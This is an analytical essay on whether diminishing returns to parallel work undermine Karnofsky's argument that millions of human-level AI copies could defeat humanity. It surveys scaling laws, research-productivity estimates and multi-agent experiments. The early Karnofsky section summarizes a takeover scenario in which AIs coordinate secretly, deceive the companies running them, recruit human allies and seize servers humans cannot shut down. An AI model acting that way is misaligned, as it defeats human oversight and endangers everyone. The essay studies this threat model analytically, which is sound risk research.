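# Diminishing returns to parallel cognitive labor as an objection to collective superintelligence

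## The argument from many human-level AIs, and the objection to it

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) poses a catastrophic risk depend on a very large population of AIs, each roughly as capable as a skilled person, all working towards the same end. These arguments do not require any AI to be more intelligent than every human. Critics object that parallel cognitive labor, meaning thinking that several workers do at the same time, has diminishing returns. They argue that output per worker falls as the group grows, so a population of millions may be much less powerful than its size suggests.

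Here, a human-level AI is one that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person can do remotely from a computer, but not much better. A copy is one running instance of such an AI. Copies share weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, but each can have its own instructions and material to work on.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Chapter 3 distinguishes three forms that an intelligence far above the human level could take. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* page defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The forum's *Quality superintelligence* page describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively far more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*,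 a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals, or people who have a certain cognitive ability with people who lack it.

The form of superintelligence that matters most here is collective superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, following Bostrom, defines it as a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform every existing cognitive system across many general fields. Such a system improves when it gains members or when its members organise themselves better. According to Bostrom, a collective does best on problems that split into parts its members can work on at the same time, and is much less useful on problems that do not.

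Human organisations show both the benefits and the limits of parallel work. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone at once or sell coffee in thousands of places, which no single person could do. But no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists in Einstein's place would probably not have arrived at general relativity. Bostrom does not count companies as collective superintelligences, because he reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any present human group. One commenter under *Superintelligence 5* found this odd, because it makes the threshold depend on how capable existing groups are. But a relative threshold is sensible for asking whether AIs could overpower humanity, since the AIs would be up against existing groups.

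The same guide finds the collective form at a disadvantage to the speed form because the task has to be divided, the parts have to communicate, and no part runs any faster than before. In its example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only somewhat sooner than one person would. One advantage of a group over one person is that its members can bring different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

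Bostrom did not expect the three forms to remain separate. They differ in what he called direct reach, the tasks that each can do itself. But each could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A collective that lacked some ability might therefore still do the research that produces a system that has it.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known version of the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). By "defeat" he meant something literal: that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He first recalled the usual case, in which an AI vastly more intelligent than humans invents weapons and plans that nobody can match. He then argued that the danger does not depend on any such AI. Karnofsky did not number his premises, but the argument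 runs in four steps:

1. Whoever trains a human-level AI can run a very large number of copies of it.
2. The copies can work together.
3. Their combined ability and resources rival those of humanity.
4. A population with that ability and those resources could defeat humanity if it tried.

The reason given for expecting so many AIs is that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Based on cost estimates that Karnofsky adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regarded this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they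 had, and the population might reach billions.

Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would cooperate. He asked readers to suppose that, for some reason, humans keep designing AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and to consider what would happen next. He left the question of whether AIs would want this for other essays. He discussed how they would coordinate only in a footnote, where he wrote that there seemed to be many options, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other.

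Karnofsky then argued that the AIs could reach parity with humanity. Each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, engineer or trader, and together they might run a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one, though he admitted that it is hard to say how quickly this would happen. In the last step of his argument, the AIs go from parity to defeating humanity by acquiring property and servers that humans cannot shut down. They might do this by recruiting human allies or deceiving the companies that run the AIs, and could then use these sites as a base for weapons research and for building up military equipment. Karnofsky summarized his argument by writing that "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans", and he compared the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack over the internet.

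In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, readers questioned how the AIs would coordinate. One asked how they could come to trust each other when their overseers could read the same mailboxes, or pose as an AI and ask about the plans. Another said that coordinating billions of AIs is hard, and thought they would need some kind of government if they had no market to solve the problem. In reply to a related question, Karnofsky said that the essay's scope did not include whether AIs would share enough goals to team up.

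That reply is fair about motives, but coordination also involves organising the work. Even copies that want the same outcome and trust each other to pursue it have to divide a job, wait for parts of it and fit the results together. The objection from diminishing returns concerns how much a group achieves once everyone in it is willing, so an objector can grant that the AIs are completely united in purpose.

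### What the objection denies

An objector accepts that very many copies could exist (premise 1) but denies, on four grounds, that their number makes them equal to humanity (premise 3). First, dividing a task, communicating and combining results take time, computation and information, and this coordination overhead grows with the group. Second, some steps cannot begin until others have ended, so the longest chain of such steps, the critical path, sets a minimum completion time however many workers there are. Third, copies of one AI tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them check and correct each other less well than a thousand independent minds would. Fourth, researchers, human or artificial, need computing power, data and physical equipment, and adding researchers does not add more of these.

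These grounds rest largely on experience with human groups, and AIs would differ from human staff in ways that could weaken them. *Superintelligence 5* lists several differences from Bostrom's chapter, including that digital minds could share memories and that duplicates could have the same goals. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, adds that an AI could put more computing power into one larger mind, whereas a company can only hire more people and have them talk to each other. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* notes that humans can't easily be split into separate cognitive modules, which limits how a human organisation can be designed. These differences mostly affect communication and loyalty. They would not shorten an experiment that takes a year, and exact duplication makes the problem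 of shared mistakes worse.

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish three claims about what happens as a group grows. Let Y(N) be what N copies achieve in a fixed time, as a multiple of what one copy achieves alone in that time.

- Returns diminish: each further copy adds less than the one before, so Y(N + 1) − Y(N) shrinks as N grows.
- Returns stop: beyond some number of copies, further copies add nothing, and Y(N) stays at a ceiling.
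- Returns never reach a given level: Y(N) remains below some threshold T for every N that anyone could actually run.

Let T be the level of output at which the AIs rival humanity. Only the claim that their output stays below T contradicts Karnofsky's conclusion, and neither diminishing returns nor a ceiling on output implies that claim. Suppose, for illustration, that output grows as the square root of the number of copies, so that 300 million copies do the work of about 17,000. If T is 10,000, they pass it. If T is 50,000, they fall short, but 2.5 billion copies would reach it, and Karnofsky expected the population to grow into the billions. If returns instead stop at a ceiling of 30,000, the copies still pass a T of 10,000, but no number of them could reach 50,000. Running more copies is therefore a good answer to someone who has shown only that returns diminish, but not to someone who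 has shown that they stop below T.

The threshold also isn't fixed, because humanity too consists of many minds working in parallel, and whatever holds back a large group of AIs may hold back a large group of people. Under the same square-root rule, 300 million copies would be 6% as numerous as the 5 billion people of working age but would produce about a quarter as much. Diminishing returns that apply equally to both sides therefore favour the smaller one. Objectors need to argue either that the limits affect copies more than people, or that defeating humanity takes much more than matching it.

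An exchange in the comments on *Superintelligence 5* shows how easily diminishing returns can be confused with returns that have stopped. Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist, counted from four different lists, fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientific journals rose by about as much over the same period, and he guessed that the number of scientists did too. He concluded that, to a first approximation, adding scientists now accomplishes nothing. A commenter who had done experiments on graphene replied that researchers do the easy experiments first and that each of his own had been much harder than the last. He also asked whether science would keep up its present rate of progress if it were cut back to its size in the 1700s. It very likely would not, which would mean that returns have diminished but not stopped.

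Goetz had not published his data at the time, and lists of great discoveries are a poor measure of progress, since their compilers tend to pick a few top entries from every period regardless of how much was discovered. Such figures are also hard to apply to AIs. Problems getting harder over two centuries is different from workers getting in each other's way in a single year, and only this crowding concerns parallel labor.

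### Strategic capability and total output

Y(N) stands for achievement in general, and much depends on which kind of achievement it measures. The argument requires strategic capability, which is the ability to make and carry out plans that achieve large goals against opponents who adapt. Chapter 6 of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises, lists something close to this among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. He called it strategizing and described it as achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. The other five are economic productivity, technology research, hacking, social manipulation and improving the AI's own intelligence.

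Total output, such as lines of code written or customers served, is a sum over workers, so twice as many programmers on unrelated programs write about twice as much code. Plans do not add up in this way, because a group that draws up a thousand mediocre plans can carry out only one or a few of them, and the thousandth helps only if it is better than the others and somebody recognises that it is. Arbital contrasts two companies. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could alone. A company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 could have picked out its strongest player but would not have played far above that player's level. Arbital judges that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee. The entry gives two good examples but no measurements,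 so this claim is best treated as a plausible conjecture.

Large organisations are also often slow to respond to opponents who adapt. Code that works today will work tomorrow if nobody interferes with it, but the value of a move in a conflict depends on the reply. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shoplifter at Target, the American retailer. An employee may stop the thief at once, but that is one person's reaction. The company's greater intelligence shows only in procedures it worked out months or years earlier. A population of AIs might have the same weakness whenever events departed from the plan, unless its members could confer much faster than people do.

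The number of AIs still matters to strategy, because a mediocre strategist with enormous resources can beat a good one with few. The definition covers carrying out plans as well as making them, and much of that work can be divided among many AIs, such as searching computer systems for security holes or writing to possible allies.

The objection also doesn't deny that many human-level AIs would be economically powerful. Much of the work in an economy consists of separate jobs for separate customers, and copies doing these jobs would hardly need to coordinate. With enough customers and hardware, hundreds of millions of copies would produce close to hundreds of millions of times as much as one. An objector can accept almost all of Karnofsky's account of a virtual economy and still doubt that it would give the AIs the power to defeat humanity. But wealth buys some of the other things on Bostrom's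 list, and Karnofsky expected the AIs to spend theirs on servers, human allies and weapons research. An objector who accepts that the AIs would be wealthy therefore has to explain why these purchases would not make up for their weaknesses as strategists.

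## How output grows with the number of workers

The square-root rule in the previous section was only an illustration. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several formulas for a group's output. For a million workers, the results range from slightly less than one worker's output to many thousands of times as much. In each formula below, Y(N) is again the group's output in a fixed time, as a multiple of one worker's.

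### The power law

The simplest formula, Y(N) = N^λ, comes from growth economics, the study of why economies become richer over time. Y is output, N is the number of workers, and λ (lambda) is the parallel exponent. Doubling the workers doubles output if λ is 1, multiplies it by about 1.6 if λ is 0.7, and multiplies it by about 1.3 if λ is 0.4. The formula assumes that this factor is the same at every size, so going from one worker to two multiplies output by as much as going from 500,000 to a million.

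Economists trace the formula to a model by Charles Jones. Many models of the time implied that growth would speed up as research expanded, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the records of industrialized countries contradict this. A common way of writing his alternative is

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · N^λ

A is the level of technology, so the left side is its growth rate. N is the amount of research input, and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, while λ accounts for crowding at a single moment. The equation separates these last two effects, which Phil Goetz's figures on scientific advances combined.

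Economists call the crowding effect "stepping on toes". As Phil Trammell explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), doubling every input to a factory can at least double its output, but two research teams that do the same work gain almost nothing from the duplication, because two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one. Patent races cause some of this duplication, since several firms run similar programs and only the first to finish gets the patent.

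Running several attempts at once can still be worthwhile. Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a study for the US Air Force, recommended parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of development, especially when nobody knows which approach will work and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. If each approach has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten teams on ten approaches have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and 44 teams on 44 approaches have a 99% chance. More teams than that add almost nothing. The chances are lower if the approaches tend to fail together.

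### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule about fixed jobs in which some share of the work, s, cannot be split. Suppose that a job would take one worker 100 hours and that one of those hours is unsplittable, so s is 1%. Ten workers get through the other 99 hours of work in 9.9 hours and need one more hour for the rest. They finish in 10.9 hours, about 9.2 times sooner than one worker would. A thousand workers need about 1.1 hours, and a million need one hour and a third of a second. The general formula is

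Y(N) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the term (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of 1/s. If 1% of the work cannot be split, the ceiling is 100 times the output of one worker, and if 0.01% cannot be split, it is 10,000 times. The formula does not determine s, so anyone who uses Amdahl's law against collective superintelligence needs separate evidence about how much of the work in question has to wait for other work.

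Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same reasoning to science. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job gets done only about 1.65 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise that to 1.67. Duraisamy admits the analysis is simplistic, because it assumes that the other bottlenecks stay as they are while AI improves.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how human effort scales in work with AI, contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, under which a larger group takes on a larger job instead of finishing the same one sooner. Suppose that a million workers spend 1% of their time waiting for an unsplittable step and the other 99% on separate tasks. One worker would need about 990,000 times as long to do the same work. An unsplittable 1% limits the speed-up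 on a fixed job to a hundredfold, but it barely reduces the group's output when the job grows with the group.

Which law applies depends on the goal. The amount of work can grow with the workforce when the goal is to serve customers or search more computer systems for security holes. Designing one weapon before an opponent can respond is much closer to Amdahl's case, because working on a second design does not finish the first one sooner.

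### The universal scalability law

Neil Gunther, who studied the performance of computer systems, added a term for the cost of keeping workers consistent with each other. His universal scalability law is

Y(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The coefficient α measures contention, the time workers lose waiting for something only one of them can use at once. The coefficient κ (kappa) measures the time workers spend keeping up with what every other worker has done. The total time spent keeping up grows roughly with the square of the group's size, because a group of N workers has N(N − 1) links between workers, counting each direction separately.

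If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with α in place of s. For any κ above zero, output rises to a peak at about √((1 − α)/κ) workers and then falls. With α at 0.01 and κ at 0.000001, the peak comes at about 1,000 workers, who together produce about 83 times as much as one worker. A million workers would produce slightly less than one worker, because they would spend nearly all their time keeping up with each other.

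Whoever runs the group can avoid that fall by leaving the surplus workers idle, which keeps output at its peak of 83. They can also divide the million into a thousand teams of a thousand. If each team has a separate job and doesn't need to confer with the others, the teams together do the work of about 83,000. Gunther's law is therefore a serious limit on a single project in which everyone must keep up with everyone else, but a much weaker one on a population that can split into independent projects. The values of α and κ used here are only illustrative. Engineers can fit them to measurements of a computer system, but a large group of AIs working on strategy would need its own measurements.

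### Trammell's bound

Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes a different ceiling for research. He argues that effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or AIs divide research, carry out the parts, coordinate them and combine the results. His example is Anthropic's "agent teams" feature, which coordinates many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power at once.

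If researchers are the only raw input, the simplest version of the bound is

E = min(N, P)

where E is the effective number of researchers and P is the largest number that current technology can keep usefully busy. When N is below P, adding researchers helps as it does in the standard models. When N is above P, further researchers add nothing until P rises.

Trammell supports the bound with the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce each robot faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, and would probably need several rounds of this before the factory ran any better.

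Under the power law, enough engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. If 100 engineers could do it in a year, the work would have to go 52,560 times faster. With λ at 0.7, that takes about 5.5 million times as many engineers, or 550 million people. A lower λ raises the number of engineers, but the prediction is still absurd. Trammell therefore considers it implausible that λ stays constant for any number of researchers. The standard models include diminishing returns, but they still allow progress to be arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it.

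Trammell does not claim that physics fixes the ceiling. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might rebuild the factory much more quickly. But these tools have to be built first, so P is finite at any given moment. Whether progress would accelerate depends on how quickly P could rise once AIs do the research.

AI researchers cannot avoid the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, because there are too many possible experiments. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit. With present technology, a structure that stored them all would be too large for light to cross in many times the age of the universe. So researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose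 better after seeing earlier results.

Trammell has no estimate of P, which weakens the proposal. He thinks that in the past parallelization technology usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. If he is right, we can't learn from history where the ceiling is, because a group that hasn't reached its ceiling behaves exactly like a group without one. The robot factory makes it very plausible that some ceiling exists, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling for a large AI project is a thousand copies or a billion.

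### The formulas side by side

The table gives output as a multiple of one worker's. The last row applies Trammell's bound with an invented capacity of 10,000 researchers, and uses the power law with λ = 0.7 up to that capacity.

| Formula | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | 1,000,000 workers | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, λ = 0.7 | 5.0 | 126 | 15,800 | no limit |
| Power law, λ = 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 | 250 | no limit |
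| Amdahl's law, s = 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Universal scalability law, α = 0.01, κ = 0.000001 | 9.2 | 83 | 0.99 | 83 |
| Scarcer of researchers and capacity, P = 10,000 | 5.0 | 126 | 630 | 630 until P rises |

For small groups, the power law predicts the least output of these formulas. When λ is 0.4, a thousand workers achieve only 16 times as much as one, compared with 91 times under Amdahl's law. But the power law overtakes Amdahl's law at about 100,000 workers and continues to rise. Under the power law, T^(1/λ) workers achieve T times as much as one, however large T is.

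The power law therefore cannot support the strong form of the objection, that no number of copies would be enough. That claim requires a ceiling on output, which would have to come from Amdahl's law, Gunther's law or Trammell's bound. The power law can still support a weaker claim, that the number of copies required is more than anyone could run. If λ is 0.4, reaching a million times one worker's output would take 10^15 copies, far more than the hundreds of millions or billions in Holden Karnofsky's argument. If λ is 0.7, it would take about 370 million, which is close to his starting figure. The weaker claim thus depends heavily on λ and on how much hardware the AIs could get.

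If the same ceiling applies to the copies and to humanity, the copies can't pull ahead through numbers, but humanity also gains almost nothing from having more people. Under Amdahl's law with s at 1%, for example, 300 million copies and 5 billion people would both achieve almost exactly 100 times what one worker does.

### Estimates of the parallel exponent

Economists estimate λ by comparing the resources used in research with some measure of the knowledge produced, such as patents. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many such estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, a million researchers would produce about 16 times as much as one.

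This number warrants caution. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that published results aren't typical of all the results researchers obtain. Estimates also tended to be higher in studies that measured research by the labor that went into it, and lower in studies that covered only rich countries. The average therefore doesn't measure one stable quantity, and the labor-based estimates are the most relevant to adding copies.

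People who forecast AI progress have used higher values of λ, roughly 0.4 to 0.6. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), a study of how fast AI might improve its own software, uses 0.6, though Forethought says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence about the value. This is a large gap in the evidence, because a million workers produce about 250 times as much at λ = 0.6 as at λ = 0.2.

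Some of the disagreement comes from using one symbol for different things. Forethought separates the effect of crowding from the effect of a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. In its example, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each of which thinks 30 times as fast. The extra speed multiplies the rate of software progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, where the exponent of 0.5 reflects the fixed computing power. The extra copies multiply the rate by only 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or about 2.8, where the added factor of 0.6 reflects crowding. Together the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

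The combined exponent for extra copies in this example is 0.3, half of the λ that Forethought uses. An economist who had data only on the number of researchers and the rate of progress might report 0.3 as the penalty for parallel work, even though much of the penalty came from scarce computing power. Forethought varies the combined exponent between 0.15 and 0.6 in its simulations, which is sensible given such thin evidence.

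The right value of λ may also depend on the size of the group. If λ is 0.4, a thousand researchers at an AI company would achieve as much as one of them working at 16 times normal speed. Some forecasters find this hard to believe, since a single person at that speed would probably fall well behind a leading company. But the same exponent implies that going from 100 researchers to 1,000 would have the same effect as making the 100 work 2.5 times faster, which sounds reasonable. So 0.4 could be about right for expanding a group that is already large, but too low for the step from one researcher to a hundred. If λ does fall as groups grow, an estimate from human research teams would be too optimistic for millions of AI copies.

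### Whether human estimates apply to copies

A 2023 model of AI progress by the researcher Tom Davidson included a penalty for parallel work, which Trent Kannegieter criticised as too mild in a LessWrong review. Davidson conceded in reply that this might be right, but gave two reasons why human data would exaggerate the penalty for AIs. One is that wages rise when a field expands. Suppose spending on a field quadruples while salaries double, so the number of researchers only doubles. If the true λ is 0.8, output rises by a factor of about 1.74. A study that compared output with spending would find an exponent of 0.4, half the true value, even though the penalty for parallel work had not changed.

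Davidson's other reason is that a growing field has to recruit less able people. If doubling the number of researchers lowers their average ability by 10%, the field has only 1.8 times as much effective labor. If the true λ is 0.8, a study that measured labor by headcount would estimate it at about 0.68. Copies of an AI do not become less able as their number grows, and they do not demand higher pay when demand for copies rises.

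Both points are sound but limited. The point about wages applies only to studies that measure research by spending, and it fits Sequeira and Neves's finding that labor-based estimates are higher. The point about ability also applies to studies that count researchers, but correcting for a modest decline in ability raises λ only modestly. Neither correction removes duplicated work. Copies that begin with the same weights and information may well pursue the same ideas, in which case they would duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do.

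However, copies should be easier to coordinate. Trammell notes that new copies can start with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education or training on the job. He expects that replacing human researchers with AIs could produce a large one-time jump in the number who can usefully work together. In his bound, P would be much higher for copies than for people. This weakens any objection that applies a ceiling from human organisations to AIs. But Trammell also points out that there would still be a ceiling, and a population of copies that grew fast enough could still reach it.

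Experiments on AI agents could provide better evidence than any correction to human data. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers would measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period and see when additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Keeping the problem and the period the same would help separate λ from the effect of problems getting harder as research advances. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much P can change.

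Davidson also treated a severe penalty as an argument against the objection, because the penalty applies to extra workers and not to faster ones. A low λ therefore gives AIs a strong reason to run fewer copies at higher speed. If the hardware for a million copies could instead run 10,000 copies a hundred times as fast, the faster group would achieve four times as much as the million with λ at 0.7, and sixteen times as much with λ at 0.4. How much this helps depends on whether the hardware allows such a trade, and on how much of the work is thinking that a faster AI could speed up.

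## The cost of coordinating many workers

Workers who share a job have to divide it, combine the results, and learn enough about each other's parts for everything to fit together. Someone who does the whole job alone already knows the plan and what is finished. Two workers may unknowingly do the same thing, or make contradictory changes that somebody then has to reconcile. Some information also gets lost whenever one worker explains something to another.

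The universal scalability law reduces some of these costs to two coefficients, but a group can change both of them by organising itself differently.

### Brooks's law

The best-known account of the problem comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. Brooks's law, from his book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn how the project works, and teaching them takes time from the people already working on it.

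Suppose five programmers need four more weeks to finish a program, so 20 person-weeks of work remain. Their manager adds five newcomers. For the first three weeks, the newcomers contribute nothing and take up half of the original programmers' time, so the team does only 7.5 person-weeks of work. All ten then work at full speed and need another 1.25 weeks, so they finish after 4.25 weeks, slightly later than the original five would have. If the project had 26 weeks to run instead of four, the same newcomers would cut it to about 15 weeks. Brooks's law is about adding people late, so it doesn't imply that small teams always beat large ones.

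Brooks also pointed out that communication can grow faster than the team. A group of N workers contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 workers have 45 possible channels, 1,000 have almost 500,000, and a million have about 500 billion. In a group of 481, spending one minute a day keeping up with each colleague would take up each worker's entire eight-hour day.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) note in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that the formula counts possible channels between workers, not the messages they actually send. Most pairs of people in a large organisation never need to speak to each other.

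### Hierarchy

Organisations avoid most of these channels by arranging workers under levels of managers. If each manager supervises ten people, a million workers need 100,000 managers, who need 10,000 managers above them, and so on up to one person at the sixth level of management. That makes 111,111 managers, or one for every nine workers. Everyone except the person at the top reports to one manager, so the organisation needs about 1.1 million channels instead of 500 billion. A billion workers would need only three more levels.

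Coordinating many workers through layers of managers loses information. Suppose that each worker writes one page a day, and that each manager reads ten pages and summarizes them in one. With a million workers, there are six levels of managers, and the person at the top reads ten pages a day about everyone's work. If each level preserves 90% of what matters, about 53% survives all six (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). If instructions lose as much on the way down, only about 28% survives the round trip.

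These results depend heavily on the quality of the summaries. If each level preserves 99% of the information, 94% survives six levels, but if each preserves 80%, only 26% does. If each manager could supervise 100 people, three levels would be enough, and about 73% would survive at 90% per level. Instructions don't have to pass through every level, because the person at the top can send the same document to everyone. Reports are harder to protect, because nobody can read a million of them.

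How much the loss matters depends on the work. If it simply wastes 47% of every worker's effort, a million workers would still do the work of about 530,000. Each tenfold increase in the workforce would add one level and multiply output by 9 instead of 10, which matches the power law with λ at about 0.95. That is a much milder penalty than the estimates of 0.2 to 0.6 in the previous section imply.

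But a plan can fail because of a single missing fact. If a worker discovers that an opponent has changed its defences, and the news has a 47% chance of never reaching the top, the organisation will often continue with a plan that no longer works. The same hierarchy could therefore be very good at serving customers but much worse at fighting an opponent who adapts.

### Controlled experiments on AI agents

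Researchers have begun to measure coordination costs among AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools over many steps to complete a task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 configurations, each of which combined a language model, a way of organising agents and a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

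- In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers together.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent divided the task, checked the results and combined them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debated with each other over several rounds to reach a consensus.
- In a hybrid team, a lead agent directed the others, who could also exchange some messages directly.

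The teams in the main experiments had at most four agents. Every arrangement had the same total budget for reasoning, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of a word.

Teams did best on financial analysis, where centralised teams scored 63% on average, against 35% for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effects on the business. They did worst on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the video game Minecraft. Independent teams scored 17% there, against 57% for single agents, a relative loss of 70%, and the other kinds of team lost at least 39%.

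To build a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. Teams succeeded at financial analysis, where agents could work on different parts at once, but failed at PlanCraft, where each step depended on the last. Complexity alone can't explain the difference, because the two benchmarks scored almost the same on the researchers' measure of it. Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of team, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

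Kim and colleagues also estimated that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less to gain while the overhead of coordination remains. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, single agents succeeded 52% of the time and every kind of team did slightly worse. If the threshold is real, better models will gain less from teamwork on any given task, but they will also be able to attempt harder tasks at which a single agent still usually fails.

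The threshold is only a rough guide. On a benchmark of office tasks, decentralised teams did 5.6% better than single agents, even though single agents succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than its precise value suggests, because the study used only six benchmarks and results from the same benchmark are not fully independent. When the researchers allowed for this, a single agent's score still significantly predicted performance, but the interaction between that score and the number of agents, from which they calculated the threshold, was no longer significant.

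The study's full statistical model explained about 37% of the variation among configurations not used to fit it (R² = 0.373). It was better at ranking the alternatives, picking the best arrangement for 87% of those configurations, compared with 20% for a random guess. The study is therefore more useful for deciding how to organise a small team than for predicting how well any team will do.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while centralised teams, whose lead agent checked the work, amplified them by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents, and centralised teams failed at 54%. Central checking therefore seems to prevent most of the extra failures.

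The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they also limit its relevance to Holden Karnofsky's argument. Four agents that share one agent's budget each get a quarter of it. A hundred million copies would each have a full budget, because there would be enough hardware to run them all. Kim and colleagues tested whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of thinking among several agents, which is a harder test for the team than giving each agent a full budget.

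Their results do show that communication grows quickly with team size. The number of reasoning turns rose roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. The fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. However, the curve was fitted to much smaller teams, and a larger group could organise itself so that most of its members never communicate with one another.

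### Studies that vary the number of agents

Some experiments have found an inverted U, in which performance rises as agents are added and then falls. In a side test by Kim and colleagues with up to nine agents, teams running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions for three rounds. Each copy read everything written so far before replying, and the first copy gave the final answer. Models with about 70 billion parameters often did best with an intermediate number of copies, while models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not benefit from discussion.

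The later copies in a big group have more to read, so the decline might come from the length of the text rather than from coordination. Li and colleagues tested this by padding the discussions with neutral text to the same length, and accuracy still followed an inverted U. In abstract algebra, for example, one model's accuracy rose from 61% with two copies to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight.

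That decline rests on only 17 questions per subject, with each test run three times, so 73% and 65% correspond to 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of 2026. Brooks's channels also multiply in a discussion where everyone reads everything. Li and colleagues mention an experiment by Qian and colleagues in which agents passed information only locally through a network. As that system grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, its performance rose and then leveled off, following a logistic curve.

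Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and measured how many tokens each team used, rather than how accurate it was. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, which they interpret as the point where the benefits of parallel work balance the extra work of coordination. But every team built the same applications, and total token use rose with team size, so a team of eight used more tokens than a single agent did on the same application. Token use per agent may have been low at eight largely because each agent had less to do.

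They also tested Brooks's proposal to organise human programmers like a surgical team, with specialists supporting one central figure. In their version, a coordinator divided the job among specialised agents and limited the messages between them. This system matched other multi-agent systems in quality and used about as many tokens, but took longer to finish.

All of these experiments used far fewer than millions of workers. They show that adding agents without changing the group's structure can quickly become counterproductive, which is a good reason to change the structure as the group grows.

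### Large engineering projects

Companies have run much larger groups of agents on practical projects, and some of their engineers have published detailed accounts of how coordination failed and how people fixed it. The accounts come from companies that sell the technology, and most lack a proper comparison with a single agent.

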